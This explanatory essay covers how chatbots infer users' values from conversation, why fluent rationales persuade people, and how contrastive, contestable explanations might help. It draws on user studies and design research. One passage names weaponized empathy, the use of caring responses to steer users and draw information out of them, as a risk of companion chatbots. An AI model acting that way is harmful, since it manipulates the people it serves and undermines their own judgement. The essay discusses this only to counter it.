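# Explanations that let people dispute the values an AI system infers about them

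## Inferred values, persuasive explanations and design friction

An inferred value is something a system claims matters to a person, based on their words or behaviour, though the person did not state it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make such claims from ordinary conversation. Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot for a few weeks about a demanding job, a father in hospital and a novel she never finishes. From those messages, a model can report that independence matters more to her than security and add a paragraph explaining why. That paragraph is a rationale, which is the text a model gives as its reason for an output. It may or may not describe what produced the output.

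A wrong claim is harder to dismiss, and so more harmful, when its rationale is fluent than when it is clumsy. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot over a month, then showed them the values a model had inferred about them. They warn that a smooth explanation can persuade people to accept a stance they do not hold. They want to keep explanations but add design friction, a deliberate obstacle in an interface that makes the user stop and think before accepting something.

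Most research on people who trust machines too much concerns factual decisions, where answers can be marked right or wrong. Claims about what a person is like are different, and studies of them are small.

### Values, preferences and beliefs

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. Yun and colleagues, who use his theory, distinguish values (what someone considers important) from beliefs (what someone thinks is true) and preferences (what someone chooses over something else).

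A man who takes the train to work when he could drive has shown a preference. He may also believe that cars damage the climate. An observer can't conclude from either that protecting nature matters to him in his choices generally, since he may take the train because it is cheaper or because he hates parking. A system that infers from his commute alone that he cares about nature has skipped the step that most needs an argument.

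### Schwartz's 19 values and how to score them

Schwartz's theory began with 10 values in 1992 and grew to 19 in 2012. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports that researchers have validated the theory in over 80 countries, though results from Chinese samples remain inconsistent. The grouping below follows *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, and the definitions are shortened from Yun and colleagues' descriptions.

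| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction in thought (forming one's own ideas); self-direction in action (deciding what one does); stimulation (novelty and challenge); hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success through competence); power through dominance (over people); power through resources (wealth); face (protecting one's public image) |
| Conservation | Personal security; societal security; tradition; conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others); humility |
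| Self-transcendence | Benevolence as care (for those close to one); benevolence as dependability (being someone the group can rely on); universalism as concern (equality and justice); universalism as nature; universalism as tolerance |

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) measures these values. It has 57 items, three for each value, and every item describes a person. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives one of the items on nature: "It is important to her to care for nature." Respondents rate how similar they are to that person, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

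Scoring has two steps. The analyst averages the three answers for a value, then subtracts the respondent's average over all 57 items. Researchers call the second step centring:

centred score = mean of the value's 3 items − mean of all 57 items

Two invented respondents, Ana and Ben, both answer 5, 5 and 4 on the nature items, a mean of 4.67. Ana's average over the whole questionnaire is 4.0, so her centred score is +0.67. Ben marks nearly everything high, so his overall average is 5.0 and his centred score is −0.33. Nature therefore scores above average among Ana's values but below average among Ben's. Centring removes the effect of a habit of ticking high or low and shows a value's relative importance, which is what matters when two values conflict.

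The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, collects his questionnaires with coding instructions for each. Someone evaluating a chatbot should choose the score according to the wording of the claim. They can compare "You would give this item a 5" directly with the person's raw answer, but "Nature matters more to you than most things do" needs a centred score, which a system can compute only after it has rated all 57 items. The choice can change whether the claim is judged correct. In one chart that Yun and colleagues reproduce, a participant's universalism-concern score is −0.89 from the survey and +0.25 from the model, so the two are 1.14 points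 apart and on opposite sides of zero.

The questionnaire also measures values imperfectly. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports reliabilities from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for nature, on a coefficient that approaches 1 when people's answers to the items for a value rise and fall together. People also misread items or answer as the person they would like to be. A mismatch between the survey and the model therefore shows that one of them is wrong, but not which one.

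### From a stored fact to an inference

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what a chatbot stores and what it infers. In the paper's example, Alice asks for help with an email to her manager requesting sick leave. A system can store her request as a fact. A model can also infer from it her role at work, her relationship with the manager and something about her health, none of which she has told it.

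The researchers describe two hops. The first extracts facts from messages. In their example, a user wants help with a sick-leave note, woke up with a fever again, and says she can send a client handoff tonight. The second hop derives a conclusion from those facts, "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick", with a confidence of 78%.

An inferred value is even further removed from the messages. Several values could lead Alice to feel pressure. Being dependable may matter a great deal to her, so she does not want to let colleagues down. She may care about face and dread looking lazy. Or she may need the salary and value personal security. The email fits all three readings. A model that chooses one draws on general knowledge of how people behave in offices, so its claim is based partly on information that Alice did not write.

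Companies already have uses for such inferences. Monteiro and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, chatbot platforms had memory screens where users could read and delete stored items, OpenAI had introduced personalised advertisements that draw on the context of a conversation, and developers were building "proactive" assistants that predict a user's next action from a model of that user. Despite the memory screens, users rarely see what a system infers or could infer about them. The team used its own research tool to generate inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, who then judged 215 of these inferences. The study therefore shows what a model can infer from a chat log, not what any company stores. Participants were more curious than distressed, but they were markedly less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider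 doing so.

### Why a rationale can persuade without informing

A language model can write an equally polished paragraph for a claim and for its opposite, so the polish doesn't indicate which one is true. People often hesitate or trail off when they explain a weak guess, and listeners use those signals. A model's prose may show no such signs, even when the guess is weak.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, adds to the effect. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) summarises research in which people follow a system's recommendations even when these are wrong. It also cites an experiment by Choi and colleagues with experts who labelled passages of text. Suggestions from a language model raised the experts' speed by 133.5%, but their labels shifted towards the model's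 and they overlooked several rare but important concepts. This evidence is about labelling, where a second expert can check the labels against the passage.

When a claim is about the reader herself, she has much less to check it against. A bank eventually learns whether borrowers repaid their loans, and anyone can look up the date of a treaty, but no record settles whether a person cares about tradition more than she admits. She has to compare the claim with her memories and her picture of herself. The rationale supplies material for that comparison, since it consists largely of things she said, chosen because they fit the claim. If she ends up agreeing, her answer doesn't show whether she learned something or gave in. Yun and colleagues describe a participant who had endorsed a value in the survey but played it down after the model explained that the subject had never come up in his chats.

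### Contestability, transparency and recourse

An inference is contestable if a person can see its grounds, dispute them and get it changed. Transparency provides only the first of these. According to Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, contestability requires an explanation from the system, grounds for the objection, a way for the two sides to interact, and a system that can redress a fault once it has been established. In their loan example, an applicant learns that career breaks led to the refusal and objects that her employer encouraged her to take them for training. If the lender cannot make an exception, she understands the refusal better but cannot get it changed.

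Some legal and policy texts already support people's ability to challenge automated outcomes. Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, wants people adversely affected by an AI system to have plain information they can use to challenge the outcome. An inferred value in a chatbot's profile of a user fits the GDPR wording poorly, because no decision is made until a system acts on it.

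*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestation. Recourse presumes that the decision is correct and shows the person how to change, for example by paying off old debts before applying again, whereas contestation presumes that the decision may be wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it. Recourse would be a strange thing to offer for an inferred value. A woman whose profile wrongly lists her as indifferent to nature could mention forests in every chat until the entry changed, but she would have adjusted her behaviour to suit the system, and nobody would have corrected the original error.

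Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that the standard explanation techniques, which test how an output shifts when the input does, give weak grounds for a dispute. At best they reveal that the model errs somewhere in the neighbourhood of a person's case. Three kinds of evidence are strong enough, in their view, to reverse a decision by the decision maker's own standards, and each has a rough counterpart for values, although their framework deals with yes-or-no decisions such as loans:

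- Incorrect information about the person. The message behind the inference was a joke, or she was quoting her brother.
- Overruling evidence that the system neglected. She plants trees every weekend and never mentioned it.
- Conflicting predictions from equally well-supported models. A second model, just as good, reads the same chats and names a different value.

A user can supply the first kind only if she can see which message the system relied on. To supply the second, she has to think about what her chats leave out. She can hardly obtain the third on her own, so the interface has to provide it.

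### Design friction, from interfaces to arguments

In *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions*, Cox, Gould and Cecchinato (2016) argue for restoring some of the friction that interface designers had long treated as a defect. Effortless design, they say, also leads to mindless use, such as making hasty errors or answering a work email on a Saturday night without having meant to work. They propose microboundaries, small obstacles before an action that give the user a brief moment to reflect. They compare this to keeping a credit card in a block of ice, so that the owner can still spend the money but has to wait for the ice to melt.

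Cox and colleagues propose that the effect occurs because the obstacle prompts people to switch from fast, automatic thinking (System 1) to slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They cite an experiment in which people copied numbers more accurately from a less legible font. They also point to lockouts, which briefly block the next step and improve attention, unless the wait is so long that users switch to other tasks. They describe the opposite of a microboundary as a dark pattern, a design that steers people by keeping them in System 1. All this evidence concerns everyday tasks such as data entry, food diaries and email. Cox and colleagues left open whether people get used to microboundaries and stop noticing them.

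*Pedagogical Friction in Password Creation* (2026) lists slow design and seamful design as related ideas. Seamful design deliberately lets users see where the underlying technology breaks down. By 2021, design friction had enough of a following for a special interest group at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction (Gould, Chuang and Iacovides, *A Special Interest Group on Designed and Engineered Friction in Interaction*, 2021).

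*AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) puts the friction in what the AI says rather than in the buttons users press. Sarkar wants AI to act as a "provocateur" that criticises, questions and offers counter-arguments, whereas current products complete the user's task. His example is a history professor who asks a chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy and receives the general consensus. Sarkar points out that such an answer can't be classed as correct or incorrect, so checking for errors is not enough. Much the same is true of a statement about what someone values. The essay reports no experiment on provocateurs, and Sarkar concedes that constant criticism would frustrate users. He leaves the questions of what kind of provocation to show, and how often, to later research.

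Chen and Gero have since tested design friction by giving 24 people short writing tasks with six deliberately awkward chatbots, one of which hid its reply until the user held down four keys at once. Compared with an ordinary chatbot, all six increased the workload, the time taken and the participants' sense that the text was their own. Effects on memory were less consistent. Friction helped when participants put effort into forming or interpreting the response, and hindered them when the effort went into satisfying the constraint. That distinction is useful for assessing any obstacle in an explanation, although it comes from writing tasks and not from people judging claims about themselves.

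Yun and colleagues apply Sarkar's slogan to inferred values. Alongside steps that make users commit to their own answer first, they propose three ingredients for the explanation. A contrastive reason explains why the system concluded one thing rather than a named alternative, such as dependability rather than face in Alice's case, and is meant to give the user a rival to weigh. A statement of uncertainty is meant to keep users from mistaking a guess for a finding. A snippet from the user's own messages, shown as the source of the inference, is meant to let her check whether she said it and whether she meant it that way. The proposal grew out of interviews, and Yun and colleagues did not test whether such explanations lead people to reject more of the wrong inferences.

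## Recognising when an explanation talks people out of their own view

Some people changed their minds after reading a model's reasons for its claims about their values. A few realised they had misunderstood a question, but at least one gave up an answer that nothing in the model's reasoning had refuted. Yun and colleagues recorded both outcomes in the interviews that led them to propose friction. Unlike most research on automation bias, their evidence concerns people's views of themselves, and it comes from long interviews with a small group.

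### A month of small talk and a 57-item profile

The 20 participants came from the researchers' personal and professional networks. They were 23 years old on average, and many were starting a degree or a career. Each texted with Day, a chatbot that Yun and colleagues built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed Day to talk like a good friend and bring up new topics, with no mention of values, because they wanted people to narrate their days rather than describe their principles. Participants had to complete eight sessions of at least five minutes, but on average they chatted for 3.3 hours and sent 159 messages over 24 days.

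Each participant also completed the PVQ-RR, and a language model used the chats to answer the same 57 items on that person's behalf. For each item, it produced a score from 1 to 6, a reply in the person's style, a confidence percentage and a paragraph of reasoning.

In the interview, participants first explored a map of the topics in their chats and could click on a topic to see evidence from their messages. They then rated answers that the model had written in their name to questions such as what the wealthy owe to society. Last, they compared two charts of the 19 values without knowing which came from their own survey and which from the model. After the comparison, they saw the labels and went through the model's reasoning beside their own answers.

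The model wrote its reasoning in the first person, as if the participant were speaking. The paragraph for participant P10 lists her worries using "I", so she read an argument about herself in something close to her own voice. Some participants read theirs in Korean or Chinese. Yun and colleagues found that personalised explanations strengthened trust, but they did not compare the first person with "you", so it is unclear how much the first person contributed to that trust.

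### How closely the model matched the survey

Averaged over the 19 values, the model gave the same score as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The percentages behind these averages are multiples of 1/63, but 20 people with three items per value would give multiples of 1/60.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers often fall within a point of each other. If a person and a model each rolled a die for every answer, six of the 36 equally likely pairs would match and ten would be one point apart, so the two would be within a point of each other 44% of the time. Real answers also cluster more than dice rolls do. Suppose both sides avoid the bottom of the scale and pick at random from 3, 4, 5 and 6. Ten of the 16 possible pairs are then within one point, or 62.5%. That is almost what Yun and colleagues found, even though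 the model in this example has no information about the person.

They also report weighted kappa, which corrects for this. It is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more than expected by chance, given their spread, and 1 when they agree perfectly. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones. The table gives kappa for eight of the values, along with a coefficient for how consistent the model's three answers on each value were.

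| Value | Same score | Within one point | Weighted kappa | Model's consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Universalism as nature | 36.5% | 69.8% | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Power through dominance | 23.8% | 55.6% | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Power through resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 | −0.12 |
| Societal security | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 | 0.79 |
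| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Self-direction in thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Self-direction in thought has one of the higher rates of near agreement but a kappa of almost zero, probably because most participants said that forming their own opinions matters to them and the model inferred the same about most of them. Such agreement doesn't distinguish one person from another. The value still meets Yun and colleagues' criterion for high alignment, under which having 70% of answers within one point is enough, whatever the kappa.

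On face and societal security, the model's answers were consistent with one another but almost unrelated to the participants' own. Someone who reads three such answers in a row may mistake their consistency for accuracy. The model's answers on wealth were inconsistent. It treated the power that money brings, being wealthy, and showing off expensive things as separate matters, whereas participants who endorsed one tended to endorse all three.

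The two sets of scores also had a rank correlation of about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. Part of this correlation can come from priorities that most people share. If nearly everyone puts caring for friends above owning expensive things, a model can get the order roughly right for a stranger. Yun and colleagues want readers to treat these numbers as descriptive benchmarks. They also report that the model tended to overstate self-direction and understate tradition and power.

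In the blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants chose their own survey chart as the better picture of their values, and five chose the model's. Participants had not yet read the model's reasoning, so its fluency can't explain those five choices. P5 thought Koreans like her tend to pick the middle of a scale, and that on a second attempt she would answer more boldly, as the model had. P14 said the model had done well on the questions he found most ambiguous.

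At the reported rates, an average set of 57 items contains about 17 exact matches and 19 answers that are off by one point. The other 21 or so are off by two or more, and each comes with a paragraph supporting it.

### Four kinds of wrong inference

P6, a doctoral student, had rated the item on living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model rated it 2, with the explanation that he didn't really think about this. The subject had never come up in his chats. P6 read the explanation and agreed: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

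Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias. The model wrongly treated silence as indifference. How much silence reveals depends on how likely someone who holds the value would be to mention it. In one invented example, 10% of people who care about national security would raise it in a month of small talk with a chatbot, compared with 2% of people who don't care. Silence is then almost as likely from the first group (90%) as from the second (98%), so an observer who was 50% sure that the person cares should become 48% sure. In another invented example, 90% of people who are devoted to their friends would mention them, compared with 50% of everyone else, so silence should lower the observer's estimate from 50% to 17%.

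P6 may have been right to change his answer, since his earlier answer is the only evidence against it. He conceded that the model's inferences sometimes matched his real stance better than his survey answers did, and he thought he had unintentionally revealed a wish to be rich in his chats. But he changed his mind on national security because of a true statement about his chats that had almost no bearing on whether a stable country matters to him.

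A model can sometimes correctly infer a value that a person has never discussed. Like P6, P3 had not talked about national security, but the model gave him a 5, the same score he had given himself. It based this on his interest in the strategy game Hearts of Iron, his reading about risks from AI and his plans for law school, whereas for P6 it had only the absence of any discussion to go on.

The model made a different mistake about P1, who had rated being wealthy at 5. It rated that value at 2, citing his remark that the kebab he ate for lunch was cheap but good. P1 laughed and called the link forced. One lunch is weak evidence of anything lasting, and a cheap lunch fits a student who intends to get rich just as well as one who doesn't care about money.

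P14 had the opposite complaint. He had given caring for nature a 6, the model gave it a 2, and he was surprised that it had not connected nature with his talk of meditation. That connection is also loose, although in this case it happened to support a score closer to his own. A model that followed every association its users find obvious would make more mistakes like the one about kebabs.

The model confused P10's inward embarrassment with concern for her public image. It rated the importance to her of never being shamed by anyone at 6, with 95% confidence, where she had rated it 3. As evidence, it quoted her remark that she exists as if she were embarrassed to exist, and added her people-pleasing, her guilt and her fear of seeming boring. P10 answered that she doesn't really care what other people think of her. The item measures what Schwartz calls face, which is about public image, and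 someone can be painfully embarrassed inwardly without guarding an image. P12 objected to the same confusion in his own profile.

This error is harder to catch than the kebab error, because the quotation is genuine and strong but supports a closely related idea. P10's denial doesn't quite settle the matter, because some of the model's evidence, such as her worry that people would be disappointed, does concern other people's opinions. One wrong answer at 95% confidence also doesn't show that the model's confidence was too high in general, since establishing that takes many answers.

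P19 enjoyed "psychoanalysing" the chatbot and getting a reaction out of it. The model inferred a strong desire for control from this and gave 5 to the importance of having the power to make people do what he wants, whereas he had given it 2. The reply sounded like him and the behaviour was real, but the score treated something he did for fun as a desire for power. Participants were sensitive to this kind of exaggeration. P3 praised his 5 on national stability partly because it was not a 6.

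P1 and P19 could each point to something in the reasoning, a lunch or a game, and explain it differently. P6 couldn't deny that the subject had never come up, and he had no message to reinterpret. That may be why he gave way and they didn't, though a handful of cases can only suggest it. An evaluator who has time to inspect only some of a model's rationales could reasonably start with those that infer people's values from what they never mentioned.

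### When the explanation is right and the survey is wrong

Some of the mismatches arose because participants had misunderstood the questions. P2 realised she had misread several questions about leadership. She also asked the interviewer what one term meant and, after hearing the explanation, said she would have answered as the model did. P17 read the model's reasoning and concluded that he had misunderstood some questions.

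In these cases the rationale pointed people back to the wording of the question. They could check whether they had understood it by rereading it or asking someone, without having to trust the model. P6 had no such check because he could only consult his own sense of what he cares about, which was the thing in dispute.

P16 had trouble with the item's wording. She wondered whether wanting a "secure and stable" country would make her sound like a Republican, and she thought a society should be energetic. Several participants said changing a single word would have reversed their answer. When an answer depends this much on wording, the person and the model can give different scores without either being wrong about the person's values.

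P9's case is less clear. She had given nature a 5 and the model gave it a 2. After reading the model's explanation, she conceded that she cares a lot about nature but does little for the cause, and she thought the distinction was fair. It may well be fair and worth knowing, but the questionnaire asks what is important to her, not what she does about it. If she lowered her score for that reason, she would be answering a different question.

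An evaluator who records only that a person changed an answer will therefore confuse people who corrected a mistake with people who gave in to the explanation. It helps to ask what the person based the change on. P17 could name questions he had misread, whereas P6 could name only the absence of a topic. Yun and colleagues describe such changes case by case and do not give a rate. They also caution that, because the explanations were influential, their findings may overestimate how readily people accept a model's view of them.

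### How readily people accept a profile of themselves

Thirteen of the 20 participants ended the study agreeing that AI systems can understand human values. Five moved to the strongest level of agreement that chatbots help people understand their own thoughts and feelings. These views were generous, given that the model exactly matched participants' own answers less than a third of the time. The study had no comparison group, so the change could come from the month of chatting, the interview or the explanations.

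People were similarly generous towards inferred profiles before chatbots could write fluent explanations. In *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?*, Warshaw, Matthews and colleagues (2015) showed people a profile of their personality and values that a program had derived from their social media posts. According to Good Times, a Santa Cruz newspaper, 18 volunteers from a business in the San Francisco Bay Area took part. The program sorted their words into categories that earlier research had linked to personality traits and to five broad groups of Schwartz's values, and the volunteers read the result as a short paragraph. All but one agreed that the profile captured them. Warshaw and colleagues report that people found the profiles "creepily accurate" and felt unqualified to change them much because they trusted the "expert" algorithm.

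People may have been right to agree with the profiles because the profiles were good. *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2017) ruled that out for another kind of self-knowledge by making the output random. The researchers asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. A gauge on the page, called the E-meter, supposedly showed how positive or negative the writing was, but it moved at random with every word of more than four letters and drifted slowly in one direction. The median rating of its accuracy was 5 ("slightly accurate") on a scale from 1 to 7, and nearly twice as many people rated it accurate as inaccurate.

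Participants made excuses for the gauge when its reading didn't match their own view. One wrote that they hadn't given it enough to work with. Three wrote as if it could detect how they really felt beneath what they had written. Many tested it by adding cheerful words and watching the needle, and they still found it slightly accurate. Springer and colleagues attribute this partly to confirmation bias, the habit of noticing what fits one's expectations.

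This pilot dealt with moods over a few days, not values, and the researchers adjusted the page between the first four participants. Its main lesson for rationales is that people believed the gauge's meaningless reading of their own feelings without being given one. A line of text describing an algorithm that assessed their writing was enough to persuade them. Some of the apparent persuasive effect of a fluent paragraph may also come from people believing that an algorithm has assessed them, and rewriting the paragraph would not remove that effect.

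The participants in Yun and colleagues' study were harder to fool, at least with text that was plainly wrong. They rated answers blind, including some that the model had written from random values and some from views opposite to their own. On questions that participants had devised themselves, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83 out of 6, compared with 3.70 for random values and 2.27 for opposite views. They had more trouble with bland text, and some gave middling marks to a random answer because it was nice or general enough to suit anyone.

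P6 gave a 6 both to an answer that fit his outlook and to one that took the opposite outlook. He saw no contradiction, because he endorsed something in each. People hold many values at once, so their agreement with a claim about one value is weak evidence that it matters more to them than another. This is a reason to show them the competing value too.

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found that transparency about a working emotion-detection system made it seem more accurate to some people and less accurate to others. A designer who looks only at average trust could miss both effects.

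People also expect to keep their own view when a profile contradicts it. *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development* surveyed 368 people about imagined situations. Respondents said they would correct wrong labels in a social media profile, though they showed no clear motivation to manage the labels and did not strongly believe that profiling could shape how they see themselves. But Springer and colleagues report that volunteers in Warshaw and colleagues' study, who saw real profiles and could correct them, hesitated to do so even where they disagreed.

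### The proposal, and what was already on the screen

Yun and colleagues want people to contest the link between their words and a value "rather than absorb it by default". They propose giving a contrastive reason, phrased as "here's why, and here's why not", alongside the display of uncertainty and links to chat snippets. For future research, they suggest editable chains of evidence and what-if sliders, which would let users see how small changes in the conversation would alter the inferred values.

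They propose accompanying the explanation with cognitive forcing functions, interface steps that make users reason for themselves. A chatbot could reveal its reasoning only on request, ask what the user thinks first, or wait before answering. They accept that this may not suit tools meant for quick work. They consider friction essential for companion chatbots, to keep users from becoming dependent, which they regard as automation bias within a relationship. They treat weaponized empathy, the use of caring responses to steer people and draw information out of them, as a separate risk. To counter it, they propose separating supportive content from suggestions and revealing the system's intent.

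The phrase "here's why not" can mean the evidence against the claim, which for P1 would be whatever in his chats suggested that he does want to be rich. It can also mean the case against a named alternative, such as why the model chose face for P10 rather than some private form of shame. A designer has to decide which one to build, because users are meant to doubt the claim in the first case and compare it with another in the second.

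An editable chain of evidence would let P1 remove the kebab and see whether his wealth score changed. A slider could show P6 that a single message about politics would have raised his score of 2, and so how little evidence that score rested on. Earlier studies give some reason for caution about both. People who tested the E-meter ran their own what-if experiments, and many came to believe in a gauge that was random. Warshaw and colleagues' volunteers could edit their profiles but mostly deferred to what was written there.

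Yun and colleagues' study already included some of these features. The screen showed participants the model's confidence and reasoning for every item, and the reasoning could include phrases from their own messages. Some participants were still swayed. This doesn't mean that uncertainty and snippets don't work, because the study used weak versions of them. In the two examples that Yun and colleagues reproduce, the confidence is 95% and 90%, which would hardly make anyone pause.

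None of the interviews included contrastive reasons. Every participant saw the same kind of explanation, so the study can't be used to compare explanations with and without friction. We therefore can't tell whether P6 would have kept his 5 if he had read in the model's explanation that his silence on national security was equally compatible with caring about it.

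## Writing a reason that says why this value and not another

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He concluded that people ask "Why P rather than Q?", even when they leave Q unsaid. He calls what happened (P) the fact and the alternative (Q) the foil, following the philosopher Peter Lipton.

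Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. In one of Miller's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door and is told that she was hot. That answer is good if the questioner expected her to leave the door closed, but poor if the questioner wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, because being hot was a reason to do either.

Under Lipton's difference condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, gives the example of a program that labels a picture as a crow. If someone asks why it chose a crow rather than a magpie, the beak, feathers and feet don't answer the question, since magpies have them too. A good answer would mention the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan.

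Miller also gives the rule a formal version. He describes a system as a set of variables that determine its output, and he defines a contrastive cause as a pair of settings for the same variables. The first setting helped to produce the fact, and the second would have helped to produce the foil. If a program labels an insect as a bee rather than a fly, the pairs are:

(stinger = yes, stinger = no) and (wings = 4, wings = 2)

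Both insects have six legs, so the contrast leaves out the number of legs. Miller proves that switching all the differing variables to their second setting changes the output from the fact to the foil. The user can therefore also learn from a complete contrast what would have changed the decision.

The formal version makes assumptions that can easily fail for inferred values. The fact and the foil must exclude each other, as "bee" and "fly" do. "Why does she value nature rather than tradition?" doesn't meet this condition, because she may care deeply about both. "Why does nature rank above tradition for her?" does, and so does "Why a 6 on this item rather than a 3?" The foil must also be possible, and the explainer must know what causes the output. Someone who wrote the rules for classifying insects knows the causes, but a designer who uses a language model generally doesn't.

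### How a contrast differs from a list of reasons

Most explanations that AI systems give are one-sided. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues call them "unilateral" in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025). They cite whatever supports the conclusion, including evidence that would support a rival conclusion just as well. The model wrote a unilateral explanation about P10, the participant whose inward embarrassment it took for concern about her public image.

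A list of pros and cons is fairer, but it may still leave out a rival value. A user can read three points in favour of "you care about your public image" and two against it without learning what else those two points might mean. Miller reports Lipton's view that asking "Why P rather than not-P?" amounts to asking for every cause of P, because "not-P" covers everything else that could have been true. Naming a specific alternative, or foil, narrows the question enough for a short answer.

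A contrastive reason is short because it leaves out evidence that supports both readings, however strong, so the user doesn't see everything the inference rests on. An interface can offer the full list of evidence on request, but it should show the contrast first if the purpose is to make the user compare the readings.

### Choosing the foil

A designer can get a foil from the user, from data on other people, or from the theory of values. The table applies each source to the item about the importance of never being shamed by anyone, on which P10 gave herself a 3 and the model gave her a 6.

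| Source of the foil | What it requires | Question for P10 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own answer | Asking her first | Why a 6 rather than your 3? | The explanation argues directly against her |
| The commonest alternative | Data on how other people answer | Why a 6 rather than the usual answer? | It may not be her view |
| A neighbouring value | Definitions of the values | Why face rather than interpersonal conformity? | The right alternative may not be a value at all |

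The user's own questionnaire answer is the most relevant foil because she expected to see it, but most chatbots don't have that answer. Miller notes that people are good at inferring an unstated foil from language and tone, and a system can sometimes do the same. For example, if P10 replies that she doesn't care what others think, her reply supplies the foil.

Neighbouring values are easy to find, because Schwartz's definitions show which ones resemble each other. P10's people-pleasing could reflect interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others) as easily as face. But her own explanation was private embarrassment, which is a feeling and not one of the 19 values, so a system that draws its foils only from that list could never offer it.

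In P1's and P6's cases, the best alternatives were a cheap lunch and a subject that never came up, which aren't values either. So a list of candidate foils should include ordinary circumstances, passing moods, jokes and missing information as well as the other values.

### Separating the evidence in P10's case

Once the designer has a foil, the next step is to ask whether each piece of evidence would be just as likely if the foil were true. Here is one way to sort the model's evidence about P10.

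| What P10 wrote about | If she guards her public image | If her embarrassment is private |
|---|---|---|
| Existing as if she were embarrassed to exist | Likely | Likely |
| Guilt | Likely | Likely |
| People-pleasing | Likely | Less likely |
| Fear of seeming boring | Likely | Less likely |
| Worry that people would be disappointed | Likely | Less likely |

The difference condition removes the first two rows, including the remark about being embarrassed to exist, which is the most striking part of the model's paragraph and probably the most persuasive. The other three rows remain because they all involve an audience, and the presence of an audience distinguishes the two readings.

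When the foil is interpersonal conformity, only the fear of seeming boring still counts in favour of face, because someone who hates upsetting others would also try to please people and worry about disappointing them. The designer therefore has to sort the evidence again for each foil, and can't just change the name of the alternative.

The last step is to say what would have tipped the inference. If P10 feels the same shame over things that nobody else could ever find out, the private reading gains. If she hides mistakes or rehearses stories so that people will think well of her, the public one does. A finished explanation could read like this:

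> This looks like concern about how others see you rather than private embarrassment. You wrote about seeming boring and disappointing people, which both involve someone else's opinion. Your remark about being embarrassed to exist fits either interpretation. If you feel the same when nobody could find out, private embarrassment is more likely.

P10 can answer this from memory, by recalling an occasion when nobody was watching. The original paragraph gave her nothing that specific to check. The shorter text also makes it easier to see how little evidence there is for a score of 6. A few remarks about other people's opinions suggest that those opinions matter to her somewhat, but they hardly show that never being shamed is "very much like" her. A system that sorted the evidence before assigning a score might well have assigned a lower one.

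### An experiment with predicted foils

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether a system can guess a useful foil without asking for it. They recruited 628 adults in the United States online and had them choose the best of seven exercises for each of a series of fictional people. One was Natalie, who is 62, retired and fairly inactive, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The correct answers came from a scoring formula based on a kinesiology expert's rankings, so the experiment is about factual decisions.

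To predict the foil, the researchers first asked 20 other people to choose exercises without help. They used those 100 choices to train a model of how laypeople weigh a person's fitness, goals and preferences. Given two exercises, the model correctly predicted which one a person would prefer 69% of the time. For each character in the main experiment, the foil was the exercise this model ranked highest, excluding the one the AI recommended. Designers often use the AI's second choice as the foil, but the researchers calculated that this would have produced a different foil in more than a third of cases.

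The AI recommended pilates for Natalie, with a note on the screen that many people would choose resistance training. According to the explanation, resistance training may build muscle better, but pilates does more for flexibility. The explanation left out that pilates is an indoor group activity, which the one-sided version listed as an advantage. GPT-4 wrote the sentences, but the researchers' formulas determined which differences it could discuss.

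Participants answered five questions without help, then 14 more in one of five conditions, and then five without help. The table shows how they did on the last five, adjusted for their starting level, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

| Condition | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
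| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

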